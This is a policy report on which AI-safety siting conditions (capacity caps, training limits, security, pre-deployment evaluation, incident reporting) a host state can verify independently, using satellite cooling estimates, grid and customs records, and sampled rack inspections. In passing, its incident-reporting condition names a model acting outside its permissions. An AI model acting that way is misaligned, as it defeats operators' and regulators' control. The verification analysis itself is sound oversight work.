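# Which AI Safety Conditions a Host State Can Verify Without the Operator's Cooperation

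## Host states, foreign operators and the ways of checking a condition

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. Foreign companies run many of these sites. The country where the site is located is the host state, the company that runs it is the operator, and the country where the operator has its headquarters, often the United States, is the home state. A host can attach duties, called siting conditions, to its permission to build the site, connect it to the grid or run it. These conditions mostly concern water, power and noise, but a host could also write conditions about AI safety, such as a ceiling on computing capacity or a duty to report incidents. It is less clear whether the host could tell that a foreign company was breaking a safety condition, because much of the evidence is on the company's own machines.

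Verifying a condition means establishing, from evidence the operator does not control, whether the operator keeps it. This is different from enforcing the condition, since a host may have full legal power to shut down a site but no way to learn that the operator has broken the condition.

### Who controls what

Control of a foreign-run site is divided among several parties. The host's planning law governs the land. A grid company, which the host usually owns or regulates, delivers the power. A property developer may own the building and lease it out. The chips may belong to the operator, a cloud company or a lender. The models belong to whoever developed them, possibly a tenant that owns nothing else on the site.

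At the Western Downs Digital Park, a campus of about 1.44 gigawatts planned near Dalby in Queensland, the site's developer and its AI tenant are different companies. According to *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026), Zerra DC is developing the campus with Australian Data Centres and Macquarie Capital, and the American AI developer Anthropic signed lease papers for the first stage in September 2026. Australia's environment regulator took 58 days to decide that the project needed no further federal assessment. That check covered matters such as threatened species and wetlands, not what the chips will compute. The local council has yet to decide the development application. If a local developer holds the permit at a site like this, a duty to evaluate models before deployment would apply to a company that has no models, unless the host also binds the tenant.

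Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide data on how often the operator comes from abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, they reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States, some running and some only planned. The projects are in 123 countries and represent $360 billion of investment. To find the projects, they searched 193 countries in the second and third quarters of 2024, putting one standard question about each country to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and using Google and trade databases where it returned nothing clear. They recorded 26 variables per project from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked the entries by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Because few projects publish their chip counts, the review uses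 investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

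Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53% of value. That figure appears to add the American and Chinese rows, and the Chinese row includes Chinese companies' sites inside China, so the strictly foreign share is between 48% and 53%. It could fall well outside that range, because 36% of the value has no known operator. The standard search question was about "sovereign compute projects", which probably biases the sample toward projects that governments like to announce, and the data end in 2024. Still, American firms account for about three quarters of the value for which the review identifies an operator, so a host that attracts a large AI site should expect a foreign company to run it.

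A host state can claim jurisdiction over a foreign-run data center under the territorial principle of international law, which covers conduct on a state's soil. The operator's home state can also claim jurisdiction under the nationality principle, which covers a state's nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The country whose users' data the site stores may have a claim too. Richardson and colleagues stress that none of these claims amounts to control. A government's ability to compel access to data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. The United States and China have both passed laws obliging their companies to meet government requests for data wherever the data are stored. By the review's rough estimate, American jurisdiction could reach 76% of the world's computing capacity, made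 up of the 54% on American soil and 48% of the remaining 46%. The host can reach the building, but the people who can read the logs may work in the home state and answer to its courts.

### What hosts have required so far

Thailand changed its terms for data centers in 2026, when companies were already building them. In August its Board of Investment, which grants investment incentives, said it would screen projects against four pillars: benefit to the country, energy security, water resources and environmental impact. Xinhua's *Thailand tightens data center screening against 4-pillar framework* (2026) lists the measures that support them, including a separate electricity tariff for data centers, deposits on applications for a power connection, and criteria for heat, noise, wastewater and fire prevention.

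On September 4 a new Thai policy board announced a pause on 49 data centre projects under construction and 117 awaiting permission. Accounts differ on how binding this was. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) reports that the government ordered the pause. The AFP report in Gulf Times, *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026), says it urged the sites under construction to pause, and Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* adds that the government could not enforce the request and companies were free to keep building. For the 49 projects under construction, the pause seems to have been a request. Developers still waiting for a permit had less choice, because the state could withhold it.

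The rules followed within weeks. In late October the responsible committee announced minimum requirements for location, land use, fuel storage and water management. It divided data centers into seven tiers by power demand and gave existing sites one year to comply, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026). The cabinet approved the framework on November 10. Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026) adds that operators must provide jobs and skills training and give business to local firms. None of the reported requirements covers the evaluation of AI models, their security or the amount of computing that goes into them.

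Australia's government consulted in September and October 2026 on mandatory standards for AI infrastructure, which it hopes to legislate in early 2027. Data centers between 30 and 100 megawatts would face baseline energy and water rules, and larger ones would face heavier duties (Mills, 2026, *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*). Companies that train large models in Australia would also have to meet binding safety and security baselines and tell federal authorities about "reportable AI incidents" (International Business Times, 2026, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*).

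It is hard to judge how much of this will become law. The consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), *Getting it right* (2026), has a part on conditions for AI training, with a heading on security and safety. Yet the public list of consultation topics in PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) covers energy, water, communities, infrastructure, skills and thresholds, but not AI safety. In August, Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* said it was unclear what the promised conditions on AI training referred to. Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* called the government's framework for large data centers and AI training the first that any government would legislate. So AI safety conditions on siting are still a proposal in Australia, and the reported Thai rules do not include them. Other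 hosts may have written such terms into unpublished investment agreements.

Demand for outside checks is growing. On November 30, 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Another includes quick reporting of incidents. For now this is voluntary, as Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. A host state can write a siting condition into a permit on its own authority, without a G20 agreement, although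 the home state may object.

### Five conditions and an example site

Suppose a foreign company wants to run a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, which is the electric power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. At full load for a year, the equipment would use 876 gigawatt-hours. This is an ordinary size for a commercial project. The 42 projects that Thailand approved for investment promotion between 2024 and 2026 have a combined IT load of 3,400 megawatts, an average of about 81 megawatts each. The six that applied to build in Bangkok need 9 to 23 megawatts each, while a single building at Western Downs would take about 360.

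In this example a local firm owns the land and the building, the national grid company supplies the power, and the operator has its headquarters in the United States. The operator owns the chips and rents some of them to an outside developer of models. The host is considering five conditions:

- A capacity cap: the site may hold no more than 100 megawatts of IT power, or no more than a fixed number of H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip made by Nvidia.
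- A training limit. Training produces or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model for its users. The host might allow only inference, or forbid any training run above a set total of FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that measure how much computation a run used).
- Security standards for the premises, the networks and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model.
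- Evaluation before deployment: no model may serve users from the site until a competent body has tested it for dangerous capabilities.
- Incident reporting: the operator must tell the host within a fixed time about events such as a theft of weights or a model acting outside its permissions.

### Ways of checking, and what "without cooperation" means

A host has three ways to check a condition. External signals are evidence gathered without entering the site, such as satellite images, grid data or permits. Physical inspection means entering the site to examine the building and equipment. Legal compulsion is an order, backed by penalties, to hand over information, answer questions or allow entry.

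All three can work even if the company is unwilling, but companies vary in how unwilling they are, and the phrase "without the operator's cooperation" covers at least four situations.

In the strictest form of checking without cooperation, the host has no contact with the operator. It buys satellite images or measures the heat coming off the site's roof. The operator may not know that anyone is looking, and can interfere only by changing how the site appears from outside.

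A host can also use records held by third parties, such as the grid company's meter readings, the customs service's import declarations, the builder's drawings of the cooling plant, and the chip vendor's invoices. The host does not need the operator's consent for this, but the operator can still influence some of these records because they repeat what it told the third party. A customs declaration, for example, describes the cargo in the importer's words.

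The host can also compel access by law, ordering the operator to produce its logs or admit inspectors and fining it if it refuses. This method requires the operator to act, even if unwillingly, and the operator decides how to interpret the order and how hard to search. It can also challenge the order in court or cite a conflicting duty under its home state's law.

Finally, the operator may have agreed to access before construction, as a condition of the permit, so the host need not ask for consent again. How well this works if the operator later stops cooperating depends on the kind of access. A sealed meter on the power feed keeps recording, but a right of entry still requires someone to let the inspectors in.

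Each of the three ways of checking can occur in more than one of these situations. An inspection can rest on a statute or a clause in the permit, and power data can come from the grid company or a meter the host installed.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar classification, but for one country checking on another, where the cooperation at issue is that of the suspected government. It sorts ten methods into three groups. National technical means need little or no access. These are remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Hardware-dependent methods use chips that report their location or their unauthorized use, and they require rules about how manufacturers design the chips. A host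 state checking a company on its own soil is better placed. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as a way to get grid data, while a host can ask the utility that bills the site. Inspections, for which they assume a treaty, may need only a domestic law or a permit clause. They also warn that a data center inspection would probably reveal unauthorized training only if the chips kept logs of their activity, and this applies equally to a host state.

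### The trace test

For each condition, the host can ask what trace a breach would leave, who holds that trace, and whether the operator can alter it.

If the operator breaks the capacity cap at the example site by installing and using 150 megawatts of equipment, the site draws more power. The grid company holds the meter record, and the operator cannot rewrite it. The operator could keep the extra power off the meter by installing its own generators, but these burn fuel, give off heat and take up room, which creates new evidence that the operator does not control. With incident reporting, by contrast, the operator may hold all the evidence. If a model at the site does something it should not, and an engineer fixes the fault without anyone telling the host, the only traces are log entries and internal messages, unless the event did damage outside the site. The operator can delete these records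 or never create them.

A condition is declaratory if its breach leaves no trace that the host can find through external signals, physical inspection or legal compulsion. The host can then rely only on the operator's word. A declaratory condition may still be worth having, since a false statement to a regulator can carry penalties if it is discovered, but the host should not count it as verified.

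A trace also has to distinguish breaches from ordinary operation. A test's false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases it wrongly flags, and a rate that looks low can cause problems when the test is repeated. Suppose the host tests the example site every month with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the monthly results are independent, a compliant operator has a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If every flag leads to an inspection, the host will either strain its relations with the operator or begin to ignore the test.

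### Correct declarations and complete ones

Most siting conditions begin with the operator declaring how many chips it has, which models it runs or what incidents occurred. The host can check whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete, but the second is much harder. An inspector can verify the number of chips declared for a hall by counting them there, but would have to search everywhere else to establish that no undeclared chips exist. Wasil and colleagues similarly distinguish confirming that known data centers follow the rules from finding unauthorized ones.

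Thailand had trouble compiling a complete list of its data centers even before it had any AI safety conditions to check. Investors had applied separately to electricity utilities, water authorities and local building regulators, so no single body had full information on a project. Some data centers had also registered as other kinds of business, such as warehouses. The Nation Thailand reports that the government had to collect information from 16 agencies to establish that 35 projects were operating. The government now plans a separate business category for data centers and a dashboard showing the status of each one. A register is a workable remedy for data centers like these, which are large buildings with heavy power connections.

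At the example site, completeness means something different for each condition. For the capacity cap, it means that there is no unlisted hall and no second site under another company's name. For the training limit, the host must also rule out that the developer split one large run between this site and others abroad, keeping each part below the threshold. For evaluation before deployment, it means that the operator submitted every deployed model for testing and changed none of them afterwards. Incident reporting depends almost entirely on completeness, because an operator that wants to hide an incident can file no report instead of a false one.

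## Measuring a data center's capacity from outside

Of the five conditions, the cap on installed capacity is the easiest to check from outside. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the operator must remove that heat with large equipment, which usually stands outdoors. An analyst can count this equipment in a satellite image to estimate how many megawatts of chips the site could cool.

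Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to measure a data center's capacity from outside. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the growth of AI, and its database covered 86 data centers by September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*.

### From a satellite image to megawatts

The first step is to find the site. Epoch AI follows company announcements, news stories, permits and social media, then searches satellite images of the area they indicate. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked there for recently cleared land and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A host state can skip this step for a site it has licensed, but not for one an operator is hiding.

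The researchers then look for three kinds of equipment that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along its sides. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, the substation looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building.

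The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is cheap for a government. Most of the equipment is recognizable at 50 centimeters per pixel, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30. Persistent cloud can delay a usable image in rainy regions.

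The next step is to estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

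Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling plant has to be somewhat larger than the IT equipment alone would need because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. The cooling overhead accounts for this. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of the IT equipment. Without better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The example site, with 100 MW of IT power, would therefore need a supply of 120 to 140 MW.

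Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a best case for the cooling model. Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so the permit figure equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The estimate from the image is within 1% of that figure.

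This match confirms the cooling estimate but not the step from cooling to IT power. According to Epoch, cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the seven towers would imply between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building and does not explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for hotter chips in the future. If the listed figure is right, a host that estimated IT power directly from the towers would have overstated the building's capacity more than twofold.

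### How far off the estimates can be

In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The largest error was initially higher, and Epoch tuned the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites will probably be larger than this range suggests.

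Epoch estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with 100 MW of IT power, four out of five estimates would therefore fall between 71 and 140 MW. Based on the cooling equipment's specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice.

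These figures depend on the analyst identifying the equipment correctly. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers, which have large fans, as evaporative cooling towers do. Epoch applied its cooling tower model to them and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center is harder to measure because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects that design to become less viable as operators pack more power into each building.

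Smaller data centers are also harder to find, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch includes sites that will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and the example site is right at that limit.

Even a perfect estimate of capacity would not identify who uses the chips. AI developers rent computing from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch marks the user it lists for the Omaha site as speculative. A host state that wants its conditions to bind the tenant as well as the operator needs to see the lease.

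Two corrections in Epoch AI's *Changelog* show how much an estimate can depend on information from insiders. In both cases, Epoch had images of the buildings but could not tell from them what was running inside. In April 2026, it delayed its timeline for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running there. The same month, it removed five data centers and a tent building from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site because an industry expert explained that these buildings did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. The site's projected computing capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

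Images are more dependable for tracking construction. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates is the size of the example site, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Its builder, Khazna, reported on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that parts of the foundations were still missing in an image from April 3, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Before the roof goes on, a satellite can also photograph the floor of the halls, which may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

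### Colossus 2 and the missing cooling

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, the data center of his AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later Epoch used the method to dispute this, posting that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach 1 GW until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling at about 350 MW.

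The company's own figures later supported Epoch. The site now belongs to SpaceXAI, and SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company submits before selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors using 210 MW. At that rate, 550,000 processors would need about 1,050 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats the 210 MW as server power and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power for both October 2025 and mid-January 2026. Musk's claim was therefore about four times too high when he made it. The site reached 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June.

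Epoch AI has not withdrawn its January statement, and the corrections in its changelog concern other sites. But its earlier forecast was wrong. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February.

Chiller counts seem reproducible. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, with about 200 MW of cooling. Epoch counted 121 in an image from September 8 and got the same capacity.

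Musk overstated his capacity, but an operator breaking a cap would understate it, which is harder to expose. Chips cannot run at full power for long without cooling, so a lack of cooling is strong evidence against a claim of high capacity. Extra cooling is much weaker evidence of extra chips, because it may be spare or built for a later expansion, as the Omaha towers may be.

### What a host has that outside researchers lack

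Epoch relies heavily on permits but can use only those that local governments publish, while the host's authorities hold the complete files. Mechanical drawings in a building permit show the type of cooling, and knowing this would have prevented the Fairwater error. The drawings also show indoor equipment that satellites cannot photograph.

Air-quality permits list the number and size of the backup generators. Operators often size these to carry the whole site at its peak, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup than that. Building permits record floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found that floor area correlates closely with power capacity and used it, along with climate and other features, to fill in missing capacity figures. The host can therefore use floor area to roughly estimate the capacity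 of a building with no visible cooling, although the estimate will be too low if the operator packs its chips unusually densely.

Combining several sources gives a better estimate than relying on one. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A host state could make the same comparison with better documents. Because it controls its own airspace, it can also photograph the site by drone at centimeter resolution. Permits describe only what the operator planned to build, so the host should compare them with recent images.

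The most valuable records are the grid connection agreement, which sets the site's maximum power draw, and the billing meter readings, which show its actual draw. Ordinary billing readings are enough to check compliance with a capacity cap. Readings at shorter intervals are useful mainly for telling training from inference.

The meter measures power for the whole site, including cooling. If the host does not know the PUE, it has to allow the example site up to 140 MW at the meter, and an efficient operator with a PUE of 1.2 could run about 117 MW of IT equipment within that allowance. The host can avoid relying on the PUE by capping total power at the grid connection or by requiring a separate meter on the supply to the IT equipment. Neither meter would detect chips that are installed but switched off.

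### Power that does not come from the grid

Grid records understate a data center's power supply if the operator also generates its own electricity. At Colossus 1, xAI's older data center in Memphis, the grid supplies 300 MW. Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, counted 12 gas turbines there in satellite images. At about 16.5 MW each, they add roughly 198 MW. A regulator with only the grid records would miss about 40% of the site's supply.

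Four turbines of this kind would supply 66 MW at the example site. Depending on the PUE, that could run 47 to 55 MW of additional IT equipment. A 100 MW site could therefore become one of about 150 MW without changing the grid meter's readings.

Turbines are easy to count, and they need permits. In 2024, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Because the permit limited the number of turbines, the photographs made the breach easy to establish.

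Operators can also put their generators outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there. An operator near a national border could do the same, and the host state would then have to measure the power coming in on the transmission line.

On-site power generation at data centers is still mostly an American practice. The research firm BloombergNEF counted about 2 GW of on-site gas power running at data centers worldwide and 114 GW planned, with almost 90% of the planned projects in the United States (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, found 59 data centers planning about 90 GW of their own generation, some to avoid the grid and others to start before their connection is ready. Host states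 with long connection queues should expect similar requests and could require a meter on every generator as a condition of approval.

### How large an excess is evidence of a breach

Suppose the host has only a satellite estimate, and the example site is exactly at its 100 MW cap. If Epoch's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, 10% of them will be more than 1.4 times the true value. A host that alleged a breach whenever the estimate exceeded 140 MW would then wrongly flag this compliant site one time in ten.

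For a lower false-alarm rate, the host has to assume a shape for the errors. A common choice is that the logarithm of the ratio between estimate and truth follows a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is then ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28, or about 0.26, and the thresholds are as follows:

| Host alleges a breach above | False-alarm rate at 100 MW | Chance of catching a 150 MW site | Chance of catching a 200 MW site |
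|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MW | 10% | 60% | 91% |
| 154 MW | 5% | 46% | 84% |
| 184 MW | 1% | 22% | 62% |

At the 5% level, the estimate must be more than 50% above the cap before the host can conclude that the site exceeds it, and the host would still miss a 150 MW site more than half the time. Satellite estimates alone can expose an operator that doubles its capacity, but they are unreliable for detecting an excess of a fifth or a third.

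Repeating the estimate every month would not help much, because each new image shows the same cooling units and the model makes the same error. A second estimate from different evidence, such as the generators or the floor area, is more useful. If its errors were independent of the first estimate's and similar in size, the geometric mean of the two would need to exceed only about 136 MW for a 5% false-alarm rate.

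A sensible host would use images to decide when to look further. An estimate of 120 MW is slightly above the worst overestimate among Epoch's reference cases, which is a good reason to check the meter readings and the permit file but not to accuse anyone. The host could also write the cap partly in terms of equipment, for example by fixing the number and type of cooling units, generators and transformers on the site. An unapproved cooling tower would then be a breach, whatever the operator uses it for.

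### Looking for a second site

All of this concerns a site the host knows about. Finding an undeclared second site is harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size is a fairly small building with as many cooling towers as a much larger one would normally have. At 1 MW, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if operators actively conceal them.

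The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can identify even very large data centers without already knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch's coverage gives this some support. As of December 3, 2026, the group estimated that its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, although it does not try to include every site.

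A host state can start with the electricity utility's records. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so the load does not prove that a building holds AI chips. The list of such customers in one country is short enough for officials to check each one against images and company registers. If the operator split 50 MW of extra chips among fifty small buildings, neither utility records nor images would be likely to reveal them.

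### Why a power cap is not a compute cap

Megawatts measure how much electricity the chips can use, while the safety concern is usually how much computing they can do. The relation between the two depends on the chips. To convert, Epoch AI first estimates their number:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as memory, and the IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers. To get H100-equivalents, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, then divides by the speed of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Omaha site's 3.93 × 10²⁰ operations per second come to about 199,000 H100-equivalents.

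Each processor in the first cluster at Colossus 2, for example, accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts of server power, or 2.2 with the IT overhead, so 100 megawatts would support about 46,000 of them. Epoch rates each processor at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the total would be roughly 116,000 H100-equivalents.

Other chips give very different results. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* has recent figures for Huawei's site at Wuhu, for Abilene, and for Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses Google's chips. The last column of the table applies each site's ratio to the example site.

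| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 MW | 27,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 48,000 |
| Google Omaha | 199,000 | 237 MW | 84,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 118,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 124,000 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 293,000 | 210 MW | 140,000 |

The same 100 MW cap would allow about five times as much computing with the chips at Lake Mariner as with those at Wuhu.

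The cap that power places on a data center's computing capacity also rises over time as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or about fourfold in three years. In Epoch's figures for Omaha, the first building opened in April 2024 with about 40,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW. The third opened around June 2026 and added about 111,000 on another 79 MW. Epoch projects that a fifth building will add about 400,000 in 2028, again on 79 MW. An operator that replaced its old chips with new ones could therefore multiply its computing capacity without changing its power draw or cooling towers.

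The host could write the cap in H100-equivalents instead, but outside evidence of computing capacity is weaker. Where Epoch does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. On November 6, 2026, it replaced most of the newer Ascend chips in its estimate for Wuhu with a mixture that included older Ascends and Nvidia's H20. The site's estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power changed only from 199 to 197 MW. A host that had capped the site at 75,000 H100-equivalents would have had grounds to suspect a breach before the revision but not after it. To enforce such a cap, the host would need someone to identify the chips on site.

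## Counting the chips inside the building

An inspector in the hall can identify and count the chips, including any that are switched off. This is difficult at the scale of the example site, which would hold about 46,000 chips if it used the same processors as Colossus 2. The host would need to know that the chips match the declaration and will still match it next month.

Tracking chips also helps with the hidden second site, because even chips spread among many small buildings have to enter the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centers. The supply chain is easier to monitor because few companies make the chips. Looking only for very large buildings could miss a large training run, because advances in distributed training will let many sites work as one.

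### Who holds the records

A foundry, usually in Taiwan, makes the chip to an American company's design. A server manufacturer builds it into a rack, often in another country, and a freight company takes the rack to the host state. The host cannot obtain most of the records from this journey.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Model, serial number and first buyer | Chip designer and server manufacturer |
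| Export | License application or report, if US rules require one | US government and the exporter |
| Entry | Customs declaration with importer, type of goods, value and weight | Host's customs service |
| Delivery | Freight documents | Freight company and operator |
| Installation | Asset register with the position of each server | Operator |

The customs declaration is the only one of these that the host already has, and it contains little detail. Importers classify goods under an international code whose heading 8471 covers all computers, from laptops to AI servers. The host could add its own digits to the code to create a separate category for AI servers. It could also require a list of serial numbers before clearing any shipment to a licensed data center. Neither measure would stop smuggling, but the host would at least have a list to compare with the operator's.

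Import records are less complete for host states in a customs union. If servers for a data center in Spain clear customs in the Netherlands, the Spanish authorities may have no import record of them.

The manufacturer's list of serial numbers would be the best evidence, because the operator cannot edit it. A foreign manufacturer has no general duty to give the host this list, but the host could require it for import clearance. This check is much weaker if the operator designs its own chips, as Google and Amazon do, because the list is then the operator's own.

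### What an inspector can establish

Physical inspection is the most practical method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and Thiergart judge that inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the buildings, while the vast majority of the approaches they review first need years of research and development. In their scheme, inspectors count the chips in each data center and set up cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave.

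They assume that the cheating party is a government with ample resources. A company that wants to keep its permit will usually be less capable and have more to lose. Inspections should therefore work better for a host state than for the parties to a treaty, if the host state has a right of entry.

To check a rack, the inspector counts the servers, reads the serial numbers on their labels and compares them with the asset register. But an operator that wanted to hide capacity could put new chips in a server labeled as an older model, where cooling plates would cover them. The server's software can list its chips, but the operator controls that software. It is therefore worth having a technician open some of the servers while the inspector watches.

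Once the inspector knows the chip model, the host can convert the count to H100-equivalents without guessing which chips are there, as Epoch AI had to do at Wuhu.

### How many racks to check

Inspectors do not have to open every rack. If a share p of the racks differs from the declaration and the inspectors check n racks at random, the chance that they find at least one discrepancy is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

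Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all n checks miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of checks for a chosen level of confidence C:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of racks that differ | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the site. Nvidia's Blackwell systems hold 72 processors per rack, so the example site would have about 640 racks. Inspectors would not check the same rack twice, so at a site of this size they would need 56 checks, rather than the 59 given by the formula, to find a 5% discrepancy (32 racks) with 95% confidence. At 15 minutes per rack, that is 14 hours of work.

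This is far more sensitive than a satellite estimate. Suppose the operator filled a fifth of its racks with chips twice as fast as declared, exceeding a computing cap by 20%. Inspectors who checked 14 racks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the faster chips.

Sampling is poor at finding small discrepancies. If only one of the 640 racks differed, inspectors would have to check 608 to have a 95% chance of finding it. This hardly matters for a capacity cap, because one rack barely changes the total, but it would matter for a condition that banned a particular customer or type of chip altogether.

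The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognize a discrepancy when they check the rack. If they recognize only half, because they read labels and open few servers, they need 119 checks instead of 59 to find a 5% discrepancy.

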